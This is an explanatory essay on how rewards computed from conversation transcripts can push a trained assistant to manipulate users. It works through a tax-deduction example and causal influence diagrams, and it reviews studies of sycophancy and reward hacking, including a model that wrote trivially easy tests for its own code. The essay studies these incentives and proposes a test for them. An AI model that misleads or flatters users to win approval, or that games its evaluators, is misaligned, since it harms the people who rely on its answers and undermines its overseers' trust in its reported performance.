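# User replies in conversation transcripts and the incentive to influence the user

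## What is a reward based on a transcript, and who is the judge?

Companies train conversational AI assistants in stages. A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents. A later stage, called post-training, teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. In much of post-training, the model writes a reply, a person or another model rates it, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that highly rated replies become more common. The best-known version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the ratings are based on human preferences. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with the warm and engaging manner that people now expect of assistants.

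When the score covers a whole conversation, it can depend on the user's messages, which the assistant influences. For example, a user whom the assistant has misled may thank it. If the thanks raise the score, training rewards the assistant for misleading the user, even though the judge took no part in the conversation.

### How scores change a model

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. The system's rule for choosing actions is its policy. For an assistant, the policy is the language model, which assigns probabilities to possible next messages given the conversation so far. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated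 ones less likely. If one kind of answer scores higher on average than another, the updates make it more common, regardless of why it scored higher.

In the standard setup that Lambert describes, an episode is one prompt and one completion. The prompts come from a dataset, and the completion does not determine the next prompt. No user replies to the completion, so no reply can affect the score.

Multi-turn training is different. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, write a conversation as x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂ and so on, where each x is a user message and each a is an assistant message. When the policy chooses a_t, it has the full history s_t = (x₁, a₁, …, x_t). The user then writes x_{t+1}, with probabilities that depend on s_t and a_t. The reward for that step may be any function of all three:

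r_t = R(s_t, a_t, x_{t+1})

Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected sum of these rewards, usually with later ones discounted. The last argument, x_{t+1}, lets the reward depend on the user's reply, which the policy influences but does not write.

Jiang and colleagues point out that real users are rarely available inside a training loop. Developers can instead have a second model play the user (a user simulator), or deploy the policy, log a batch of real conversations and retrain on the log. Both methods produce a transcript, the written record of both sides' messages. A transcript-based reward is a training score that a judge outside the conversation computes from this record alone, without later checking what happened to the user.

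### A question about a suit

Suppose a freelance designer has bought a suit for client meetings and asks an assistant whether she can deduct the cost from her taxable income. The rules where she lives do not allow it, because she could also wear the suit outside work.

In version A, the assistant correctly tells her that ordinary clothing is not deductible, even when she buys it for work. She replies, "Great, so that's 400 euros gone. Not very helpful." In version B, the assistant tells her that she can deduct the suit because she bought it for her business. She replies, "Oh, that's wonderful, thank you so much! You've saved me a fortune." Both transcripts end there. The tax office may reject her claim a year later, but the transcript that the judge sees will not include the rejection.

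The user state is what the user believes, feels, wants and trusts at a given moment. Before the answer, in both versions, she does not know the rule and hopes for a yes. After version A she holds a true belief, is disappointed, and perhaps trusts the assistant a little less. After version B she holds a false belief, is relieved, and trusts it more. The transcript does not record this state directly, but it does record the user reaction, which is the part of her reply that responds to the assistant's previous message, such as thanks, agreement, a complaint or a correction. If she had also asked about train fares in version B, that would be a new request, not part of the reaction. The reaction is only a rough guide to the state, since plenty of people say thank you for an answer they dislike.

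Users rarely give thanks as warm as hers. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Praise or satisfaction made up 1.25% of messages. Messages in which the user tried again with some feedback (a clarification, a refinement or a complaint) made up 26.5%, rising to 83% of messages after the fifth turn. Not all of these are complaints, and the figures come from older models whose users may have had more to correct. Still, if reactions affect scores at all, a policy can probably gain more by avoiding objections than by earning thanks. The designer's complaint in version A therefore matters as much as her gratitude in version B.

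### When the user gives the score

The simplest way to score a conversation is to ask the person who was in it. A participant rater is a user who scores their own conversation after it has affected them, for instance with a thumbs-up button. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says these ratings appeal to companies because the data cost nothing, satisfied users are good for business, and the ratings could let a model adapt to each person. The ratings are also informative, since a thumbs-down, as OpenAI notes, usually means something went wrong.

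The designer example shows how the method can go wrong. In version B she would sincerely give a thumbs-up, but she would be judging the answer by a belief that the answer itself gave her. More generally, Williams and colleagues write that training to maximize a signal creates an incentive to influence its source. They add that users have malleable beliefs, emotions and preferences, and see only part of what the assistant does.

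There is decent evidence that agreeable behavior affects these ratings. *Sycophancy* is the usual word for an assistant's tendency to flatter users or side with them at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, and rated their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions and assigned about 400 people to the resulting assistants. On a benchmark where a simulated user keeps pushing for a wrong answer, the assistant told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the one without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. Participants found the accurate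 assistant less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, but they had talked with it about policy opinions and email drafts, not the benchmark questions.

Users do not always give more flattering replies higher ratings. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the ordinary model and its openly sycophantic versions. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that ratings improved as replies moved from critical to neutral or affirmative, and fell again once replies became plainly sycophantic. People can notice excessive flattery, but this does little to help the designer, because version B contains a wrong fact she was hoping to hear and no flattery that she could notice.

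In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become markedly sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

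Paying the rater does not remove the problem, because a paid rater can also be a participant in the conversation. In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces, a hired labeler chats with the model and then picks the better of two responses. Lambert lists as unresolved whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, given the risk of sycophancy. He traces this question to the researcher John Schulman.

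### The case for a fixed judge

The alternative is a fixed judge, a person or model outside the conversation that scores transcripts by a standard the conversation does not change. The judge may be a paid annotator who reads finished logs, a reward model trained on human comparisons to predict how good a response is, or a general language model with written criteria in its prompt. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) used written principles of effective learning to compare whole conversations between a teacher model and a simulated student.

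The assistant can change the designer's mind, but she does not give the score, and influencing her does not change what such a judge knows or which criteria it applies. The assistant could persuade her that the suit is deductible, but an annotator who knows the rule before reading the transcript still knows it afterwards. It could put her in a good mood by complimenting her business sense, but the annotator's instructions would stay the same. It could argue for ten rounds until she gives up and clicks whatever closes the window, and the annotator would still apply the same criteria. A reward model whose parameters stay frozen during training gives the same transcript the same score before and after any number of conversations.

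This advantage is real but narrow. Human judges are only approximately fixed, and Lambert considers it an open question how repetitive labeling shifts annotators' own preferences. A fixed standard can also be a bad one. For example, an annotator who has never heard of the clothing rule may well believe version B. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a counseling model over multi-turn conversations with simulated users and found that the reward model "remains easy to game". The policy didn't alter the reward model, but it learned to ask many questions and offer menus of options because the reward model overvalued them.

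An outside judge also lacks some of what the user knows. Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, had crowd workers read and rate conversations with four empathetic chatbots that the participants themselves had already rated. The workers' scores correlated with the participants' at only 0.32, while GPT-4's, with detailed instructions, correlated at 0.58. The outside ratings may be more accurate in some cases, if the participants' ratings partly reflected being charmed. But the crowd workers barely agreed among themselves (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.05 and 0.11), so much of the gap between their scores and the participants' looks like noise in the workers' ratings. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) found that outside assessors sometimes missed a user's dissatisfaction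 with replies that were impolite or out of date.

### What the fixed judge reads

The judge may apply a fixed standard to transcripts that vary and include the user's messages. There are good reasons to keep those messages in. Lang and colleagues describe a chatbot that asks for more details when it could have answered at once. A rater can hardly tell whether asking was better without seeing how the user responds and what the chatbot does with the response. If the assistant had first asked the designer what kind of suit she meant, the value of the question would depend on her answer. *MUSIC* (2025), which concerns reward models for multi-turn conversations, adds that judging a conversation requires assessing its coherence, consistency and use of earlier turns, which a reader of isolated messages cannot do.

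Even when each assistant message is scored separately, the judge's context can include the user's reactions to earlier messages. In the counseling experiment, the reward model scored every reply given the conversation up to that point, and the reward was the average of those scores. The user's response to the first reply was therefore part of the context for scoring the second. If the designer's conversation continued, her thanks would be part of the context for scoring the next answer.

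Some ordinary features of annotation could give those reactions more weight. For the dataset in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), outside annotators were told to assess each dialogue as if they were the user. An annotator who follows that instruction with version B has to imagine being delighted. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found a strong halo effect in ratings of static transcripts, where the scores for many supposedly separate qualities reflected one general impression. A happy ending might therefore raise the accuracy rating as well as the rapport rating. Neither study tested whether the user's thanks have this effect.

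The main question about the designer's two conversations is whether her thanks raises the judge's score for version B. The way to measure this is to compare B's score with the score the same wrong answer would get if she had replied with a flat "OK." Comparing A with B does not isolate the effect of the thanks, because the assistant's answer differs too. A judge who knows the tax rule may score A far above B even though the thanks adds a point or two to B's score. A judge who doesn't know the rule may prefer B for its cheerful answer, even with her reply deleted.

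## How can the user's state change the score of a judge that never changes?

The judge has no direct contact with the designer. If her relief at a wrong answer still raises the score, some chain of causes must lead from her state of mind to that score. Researchers who study the incentives of AI systems draw such chains as causal influence diagrams, which make it fairly easy to check which paths a fixed judge blocks and which it leaves open.

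### Posts, opinions and clicks

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) explains the diagrams using the example of an algorithm that chooses posts for a social media user. Its designers reward it for clicks. They want it to match posts to the user's interests, but not to make the user's clicks easier to predict by showing polarizing posts.

A causal influence diagram represents this problem with nodes and arrows. A decision node stands for what the agent chooses, here the posts. A utility node stands for what the agent is trained to maximize, here the clicks. Chance nodes stand for the other relevant variables, such as the user's opinion. An arrow into a decision node marks information the agent has when it chooses, and any other arrow means that one variable can directly affect another. The arrows never form a loop.

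In the example, posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. Posts also affect clicks indirectly, by influencing the user's opinion. The algorithm can therefore get clicks by matching the user's existing opinion or by changing it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that emotional users' clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong emotions could help the algorithm get clicks. The diagram shows only that this strategy is available to the algorithm. Researchers have simulated recommender systems to study whether an algorithm would learn it.

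### When an agent gains from controlling a variable

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when it can get more reward by influencing that variable. The agent must be able to influence the variable, and the variable must affect the reward. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the first condition with a chess program, which would always gain if its opponent resigned immediately but may have no way to make that happen. Similarly, the recommender might earn more clicks if the user had arrived with more predictable opinions, but no post can change the opinions she arrived with.

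The formal definition rests on a thought experiment. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, describe an imaginary environment where the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other copy has all the remaining effects. If the copy that works only through the variable can change the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on that variable. In symbols, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, some alternative decision d gives

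E_π*[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E_π*[U | observations]

U is the total utility. U_{X_d} is what the total utility would be if X had the value it would take under decision d, while everything else followed from the policy's actual decision.

Testing this condition directly would require all the probabilities in the problem. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, proves a simpler test for problems with a single decision. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path, which follows every arrow forward, leads from the decision through X to a utility node.

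If there is no such path, no set of probabilities can produce the incentive. If there is one, the diagram "admits" the incentive, which means only that some set of probabilities would produce it. Carey and colleagues prove this second part by constructing a toy case where each variable on the path copies the one before it, and real variables may behave nothing like that. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore say that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent, but never that one is present. For example, a user's clicks might not depend on her opinion, even though someone drew an arrow between them. A diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, because that depends on the actual numbers.

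### From the message to the score

In a conversation that a fixed judge scores, the assistant's message is the decision and the score is the utility. The designer reads the message, which changes what she believes and feels. Her state shapes her reply, the transcript records the reply, and the judge computes a score from the transcript:

assistant message → user state → user reply → transcript → score

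The message also enters the transcript directly, where the judge can assess it without considering the designer's reply. But the longer directed path passes through the user state, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on what the designer believes and feels.

Freezing the judge's scoring rule keeps constant how the score depends on the transcript. But the transcript still depends on the user, whom the assistant can influence, so the assistant can change the score by changing the user's state.

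Everitt and Hutter distinguish two problems. Reward function tampering is inappropriate influence on the rule that computes the reward, while RF-input tampering ("RF" stands for reward function) is inappropriate influence on the information that the rule receives. A fixed judge protects only against reward function tampering. As a possible present-day case of tampering, they mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to generate more likes. Their formal results concern agents that learn while they act. They expect many of these results to carry over in some form to training on previously collected data, which is how developers often use conversation logs, but they leave the details to later work.

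The same problem can arise where nobody's feelings are involved. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a question-answering system that earns reward when its answer proves correct. If the system is widely respected and predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and cause the bankruptcy. The system would then earn the reward because its answer changed the facts, even though the rule for checking the answer stayed the same.

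In an experiment reported in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a language model learned to shape the evidence used to evaluate it without changing the evaluation procedure. The model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, and its own tests formed part of its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. The experiment used a deliberately simple two-step setup and a 2024 model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it involved test cases rather than people.

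### What a fixed judge does remove

When the user gives the score, her state affects the standard she applies as well as what she writes in her replies. *REALab* (2020) illustrates this with a personal assistant that learns from its user's feedback. If the assistant gets the user hooked on games, her preferences may become easier to predict and satisfy, and her ratings go up. She might have objected at the start, but her preferences have changed by the time she gives the rating.

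*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that alignment methods which assume static preferences may implicitly reward a system for influencing those preferences. A designer who has been told for twenty rounds that tax rules are flexible may start marking answers by a looser standard, a drift that a fixed judge eliminates.

The protection lasts only while the judge stays fixed. If developers later retrain the reward model on ratings from users whom the assistant has influenced, that influence can change the scoring rule.

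### The suit question in numbers

Since the diagram gives no sizes, consider a simple model of the score. Let w be the reaction weight, the share of the judge's score that depends on user reactions, from 0 to 1. Over many users like the designer, suppose the average score for an answer is

score = (1 − w) × quality + w × chance of thanks

Quality is the judge's rating of the answer itself, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a happy ending also raises the judge's rating of accuracy, as the halo effect in transcript ratings suggests it might, that increase belongs in the w term. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

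| Answer | Quality | Chance of thanks | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest (version A) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5w |
| Reassuring (version B) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.4w |

The reassuring answer gets as much as 0.5 for quality because it is clear and friendly, and because the judge is not certain about the tax rule. It scores higher than the honest answer when

0.5 + 0.4w > 0.8 − 0.5w

which simplifies to 0.9w > 0.3, or w > 1/3. With w at 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.70 to 0.58. With w at 0.5, the reassuring answer wins by 0.70 to 0.55, and training on these scores would make it more common.

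One third is not a general safety limit. For any two answers where one is better and the other earns more thanks, the threshold is

w = quality gap / (quality gap + thanks gap)

Here that is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), or one third. A judge who knows less about tax might rate the answers at 0.7 and 0.6, which would lower the threshold to 0.1 / 0.7, or one seventh. A smaller weight on reactions can therefore reverse the ranking when the judge is less able to tell which answer is better. This is awkward, because a judge who can't assess an answer has the most reason to consider the user's reaction.

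The chances of thanks in the table are also much higher than in real logs, where praise is rare. If the chances were 0.01 and 0.03, reassurance would score higher only with w above about 0.94. But a judge may also respond to complaints and corrections, which are much more common. If we use the chance that the user doesn't object instead of the chance of thanks, a large gap between the two answers is plausible again.

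The instrumental control incentive exists even when w is well below the threshold of one third. At w = 0.1, the honest answer wins easily. In the two-copies test, the designer receives the reassuring message, while the judge's transcript shows the honest one followed by her delighted reply. The score would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 0.75 for the honest answer and her usual reply to it. Her state is therefore worth influencing at any w above zero, and the gain is 0.6w. Below the threshold, this gain is too small to make up for the quality lost by lying to her. At w = 0 the gain disappears, even though her reply is still in the transcript and the arrows are still in the diagram. It would also disappear if she gave the same thanks for every answer.

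### Conversations with many turns

The theorem covers one decision, but an assistant makes a new one with every message. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt et al.) describes two ways to extend the theorem. We can hold all the messages but one fixed, or treat the choice of the whole policy as a single decision. The second suits training, which adjusts the policy as a whole, but with it we can no longer tell which message an incentive belongs to.

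Farquhar and colleagues analyze the separate steps and prove that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, choosing an action at one step, has a control incentive on every later state and reward. For an assistant, this means that an early message can increase the reward much later. A compliment about the designer's business sense in the first reply might make her more grateful for the tax answer in the fourth.

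Farquhar and colleagues propose optimizing each action only for its own immediate reward, which removes the incentive to prepare for later rewards. However, that reward must not depend on the action's observed consequences. When the researchers let it depend on outcomes, multi-step reward hacking could return even though they still optimized only for immediate reward. A user's reply is an observed consequence, so if the reward for a message already includes the user's reaction to it, training one message at a time does not solve the suit problem. Farquhar and colleagues class sycophancy as a single-step problem that their method cannot solve.

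### Good teaching also earns thanks

One objection is that this argument would condemn a good teacher. A teacher who explains something well changes what the student believes, often cheers her up, and gets thanked for it, so the arrows are the same as in version B.

The objection is correct about the arrows. In one of Carey and colleagues' examples, a lecturer who wants good test results has to decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results. The lecturer therefore has an instrumental control incentive on attendance, but nobody would call that manipulation. Such an incentive does not prove wrongdoing, and an assistant that had no effect on its users' beliefs would be useless.

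Suppose the assistant tells the designer that the suit is not deductible, explains why, and lists the business costs she can deduct. Suppose also that this answer has a quality of 0.9 and a 0.7 chance of thanks. It scores 0.9 − 0.2w, which is higher than the blunt honest answer at every value of w, and higher than the reassuring answer until w reaches two thirds. In this comparison, putting weight on reactions helps because it rewards the assistant for breaking bad news in a way that is of some use to her.

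Version B differs because the thanks go up while the quality goes down. The problem is reactions that rise without a matching rise in quality, and we can call the excess *unearned approval*. Legitimate influence changes the user's state by giving her something of value, such as a true belief or a better plan, and any thanks follow from that. Unearned approval need not involve a lie. If the assistant gives the blunt honest answer and adds a compliment on her taste in suits, the quality might stay at 0.8 while the chance of thanks rises to 0.4. The compliment then raises the score by 0.1w, which is a gain at any positive w because quality doesn't fall. A low reaction weight may well mostly encourage small flatteries of this kind.

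We can't measure exactly whether a user's thanks match the quality of a response, because the two have no common unit. A rough test is whether the user would react the same way if they knew what a well-informed judge knows. The designer would probably still be grateful for the list of deductible costs, but she would no longer be grateful for version B after getting a letter from the tax office.

This test works for the suit because there is a fact to check. It works less well when a conversation changes what somebody wants. For example, a user might ask for career advice and come away with different ambitions that she sincerely endorses. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change, and finds that each either tends to cause undesirable influence or is too risk-averse. It concludes that there may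 be no straightforward solution. Legitimate influence is therefore easiest to distinguish from unearned approval on questions of fact.

The diagrams suggest where designers could intervene. Carey and colleagues observe that an incentive to influence a user's opinion exists only if the posts can change the opinion and the changed opinion affects the objective. They see little way to stop posts from influencing opinions, so they change the objective. They reward the algorithm for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so changing her opinions no longer helps it. The prediction must not include the effects of earlier posts, or the incentive returns. They also warn that removing an incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. In a conversation, the user's later questions might be a proxy for her thanks. Path-specific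 objectives, a broader family of proposals, aim to reward an agent for its effects along some paths and not others.

### Incentive, behavior and intent

The incentive is a property of the reward and the situation, and a particular model may not act on it. With w at 0.5, the reassuring answer scores higher, but reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the model tries. If the model never tells users that their suits are deductible, it is never rewarded for that answer. Carey and colleagues say that incentives predict behavior imperfectly, and that the prediction assumes the agent is "smart enough" to do what serves its goals.

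A model can also mislead users when the reward gives it no incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method removes an incentive from training but does not guarantee that the resulting policy is free of the behavior, which the model may have picked up elsewhere. The definition of an instrumental control incentive also excludes side effects. Suppose a judge who doesn't know the tax rule prefers version B without seeing the designer's reply. The designer's state can't affect the score, so there is no incentive to control it, but training would still produce an assistant that gives her a false belief.

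Intent is a further question. *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes a related test from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which asks whether the agent would act differently if its decision had no influence on the variable. In the suit example, suppose the designer's chance of thanks were 0.6 whatever the assistant told her. The honest answer would then be the best choice at every w below 1. With w at 0.5, the best choice would switch from reassurance to honesty, so the assistant was reassuring her to get her thanks. With w at 0.2, honesty is the best choice either way.

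This is intention in a thin sense, because it concerns only which answer would be optimal, not what happens inside the model. Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors repeat the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that competence often precedes comprehension. Training can make reassurance more frequent in a model that has no representation of the judge, because reassuring answers scored well. Such a model would probably keep reassuring people even if their replies no longer depended on what it said. To apply the test to a real assistant, researchers would have to train a second copy on replies that do not depend on its messages and see whether that copy tells the designer the truth about her suit.

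## Do judges score an answer differently when they see the user's reply?

The suit example used invented values for w, the share of a score that depends on user reactions. Measuring w requires experiments that keep the assistant's answer the same and change what the judge sees of the user's reply. In two published experiments, human ratings differed depending on whether the raters saw the reply. The evidence on language models as judges is more recent but less direct.

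### Ratings before and after the next message

In *Beyond Turing* (2019), Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues tested whether seeing the user's next message helps people assess the response before it. They took 30 excerpts from each of four dialogue datasets. Two came from automated systems for bus times and restaurants. The other two held conversations between people, so one speaker's line stood in for the system's response. Four raters, all co-authors, scored each response from 1 to 5, once seeing only the earlier conversation and once seeing the next message as well.

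The raters agreed with each other more after reading the reply. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.36 to 0.62 for the bus system and from 0.49 to 0.59 for the restaurant system. For the two sets of human conversations, it rose from 0.20 to 0.29 and from 0.17 to 0.35. The scores with and without the reply were equal in 46.3% of cases. The score with the reply was lower in 35.0% and higher in 18.6%.

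In one excerpt, the bus system answered a caller with a help message that seemed out of place, and the answer scored 2. The score rose to 5 when raters could see the caller's reply, which gave a street name as if nothing had gone wrong. In another excerpt, someone asked how hard a climb would be and got a clear answer, which scored 5. The score fell to 3 when raters could see the user's next message, "What did you do last week?" Nobody in these excerpts gives thanks or complains, so the raters must have inferred how satisfied the user was from how the conversation continued.

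However, the two scores measured different things. Raters were instructed to base the first on their own opinion of the response, and the second on what the user thought of it, judging by the user's reply. A drop from 5 to 3 therefore doesn't mean that a rater changed their mind about the response. The better agreement may only show that it is easier to tell whether a user is annoyed than whether the response served them well.

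The paper's other main result has the same problem. The raters labeled 1,250 responses from the bus data, and the researchers trained a simple classifier on words and word pairs to predict the score the raters gave after seeing the reply. The classifier was right 60.3% of the time using the reply alone, 54.6% using the earlier conversation and the response, and 65.8% using the response and the reply. This is partly circular, because the raters had to base that score on the reply. An independently established outcome, such as whether the caller got the right bus, would be a fairer target.

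The result is still a useful warning about reward models. If annotators label responses by what the user seems to think of them, a model trained on those labels can predict them fairly well from the user's words alone. Eskenazi and colleagues present this as an opportunity, since a satisfaction model that needs only the reply would take few resources to train. Used as a training score, such a model would have a w of 1.

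### A hundred film recommendations

A larger experiment used more similar questions in its two conditions. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, took 100 turns from a collection of conversations about film recommendations. They randomly assigned 84 crowdworkers to see either the request and the recommendation alone or both plus the user's follow-up. Three workers rated each turn from 0 to 100 on four qualities. The agreement columns give Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa.

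| Quality | Median without reply | Median with reply | Agreement without reply | Agreement with reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 71 | 65 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Usefulness | 70 | 56 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Interestingness | 37 | 50 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Explanation quality | 25 | 22 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The differences in mean rating were statistically significant for usefulness and interestingness, but not for relevance or explanation quality.

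The 14-point drop in usefulness is hard to interpret because workers had instructions to rely on the user's reply when rating usefulness. Part of the drop comes from workers following those instructions. For example, if a user replies that she has already seen a recommended film, the recommendation is of little use to her, however well it fits her request.

The rise in interestingness is the closest either experiment comes to showing that a pleased user raises a score. Workers read the same recommendation in both conditions, and the researchers describe no instruction to consult the reply when rating interestingness, yet the median was 13 points higher when workers saw the reply. According to the paper, replies such as "sounds good" and "you are funny" helped workers agree. The rise is not clearly a mistake, though, because the definition of interestingness included making the conversation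 more enjoyable for the user.

Relevance scores look stable on average, but individual scores changed in both directions. Siro and colleagues report that workers who saw the follow-up often gave high scores to irrelevant recommendations when the user accepted them. Workers could also give low scores to relevant films that the user disliked. The paper gives no figures for how often this happened. Workers were rating how well the response addressed the user's request, and a user who accepts a different kind of film hasn't changed what she asked for. The designer's thanks could affect the accuracy score of version B in the same way.

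Seeing the reply made these workers agree less on three of the four qualities, whereas agreement rose in all four of Eskenazi and colleagues' datasets. A likely reason is that Eskenazi's raters had switched to reporting the user's opinion, while most of Siro's workers had an extra piece of evidence and no rule for weighing it.

Siro and colleagues argue that the reply helps with ambiguous requests. For each quality rated, they looked at the 48 to 50 turns on which workers disagreed most without the reply. When workers could see the reply, 18 to 25 of those turns fell into the half with less disagreement. But if the researchers split each condition at its own median, about half the turns would have moved there by chance.

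They also asked workers what they had relied on. Some searched online when judging usefulness, but fewer did so when they could see the user's reply. An annotator assessing the suit answer might do the same. He might look up the tax rule if he couldn't see the designer's reply, but assume the answer was fine if he had read "You've saved me a fortune". If so, the reply would affect the score partly by replacing a check he would otherwise have made.

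The experiment's one machine judge, GPT-3.5, received the same instructions and examples. Its interestingness ratings changed significantly when it saw the reply, but the paper's introduction and results section are inconsistent about which of its other ratings did. The model is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

In a second study, *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) hid the user's next message from workers who judged relevance and showed it to those who judged usefulness. They wanted relevance scores to depend on whether the recommended film met the request, and usefulness scores to reflect what the user made of it. The reply sometimes confused the usefulness raters. When a user named a different film she would watch instead, they could not easily tell whether the recommendation had helped. Workers did not rate the same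 quality both with and without the reply, so the study can't show how much the reply changed the scores.

### What recent tests of model judges measured

A judge influenced by the user's thanks might also be influenced by other opinions about an answer. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested for bandwagon bias, the tendency to side with a stated majority. They took 500 pairs of answers for which people had already marked the better one and, without changing either answer, told the judge that most people preferred the worse one. They measured the share of initially correct choices that became wrong.

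All eleven models tested this way switched some of their choices. OpenAI's o4-mini switched 8.8% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 15.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 19.5% and GPT-3.5 43.6%. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better or worse.

Some of this is probably instability rather than deference to the majority. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. A nearly undecided judge may change its answer after almost any change to the prompt. The comparison has no control that inserts an irrelevant sentence in place of the majority opinion.

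This experiment suits the study of reactions because it keeps the answers the same and changes what surrounds them. But the claim that 90% of people prefer the second answer is a direct cue to choose it, while the designer's thanks is one person's response to one answer, with no comparison. Zhou and colleagues also did not run the bandwagon test on reward models. They tested seven reward models on flattering answers, and between 10.5% and 20.5% of initially correct preferences became wrong. However, that flattery came from the assistant, so the result is little evidence about gratitude from the user.

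*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each model another model's conflicting answer and reasoning. In one condition, these arrived as the user's next message. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side in a new prompt and chose the more accurate one. On average, the models adopted the conflicting answer 56.1% of the time in conversation and 43.6% side by side. When a model's first answer was right, it abandoned that answer in 45.2% of conversations and about 31% of side-by-side comparisons. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which adopted the conflicting answer more often in the side-by-side condition.

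The wording of the challenge also mattered. When a user wrote only "The answer should be C", the model switched to that answer 84.5% of the time. It switched 24.1% of the time when a more formal message gave the answer, also without reasons, and asked the model to assess it alongside its earlier analysis. Tone may not explain the whole gap, because the formal message also gave different instructions.

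These rates shouldn't be applied to transcript judges. The models were defending their own answers against someone who disagreed, and no user thanked them or expressed feelings. A transcript judge doesn't have to reply to the user. The side-by-side condition is closer to a judge's task, and its lower rate is mildly reassuring, but that condition also stopped presenting the objection as coming from a user. Kim and Khashabi did not test a model reading a conversation in which a user challenges another assistant.

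Work on emotion has a similar gap. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models often criticized the narrator when a post was presented as an unnamed person's account, but they withheld between 27.7% and 46.3% of those criticisms when the same post was presented as the user's message. Most models withheld more when they were told about the user's recent mood, and the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose by 17 to 25 percentage points. Negative moods, particularly loneliness and distress, had the largest effects.

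So a user's feelings can soften what a model tells that user. But Li and colleagues mentioned the user's mood only when the model was talking to that user, so their results don't show whether an outside judge would soften too. Testing that would require mentioning the narrator's sadness in the third-person version as well. The feelings also came before the model's answer, so they were not a reaction to it.

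### The swap test

A more direct experiment, called a swap test, would give a judge several copies of a transcript that differ only in the user's last message. A brief search found no published swap test of a current model judge.

The experiment starts with conversations that end on an assistant message. For each one, the researcher adds a neutral reply ("OK."), a grateful reply or an angry reply, and the judge scores every copy separately. Let s be the conversation up to the assistant's last message, a that message, and J the judge's score. Over n conversations, the sensitivity to thanks is

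Δ_thanks = (1/n) Σ [J(s_i, a_i, grateful) − J(s_i, a_i, neutral)]

The sensitivity to anger, Δ_anger, is the same average, calculated with the angry reply instead of the grateful one. If the user's reaction doesn't affect the judge's scores, both sensitivities should be close to zero.

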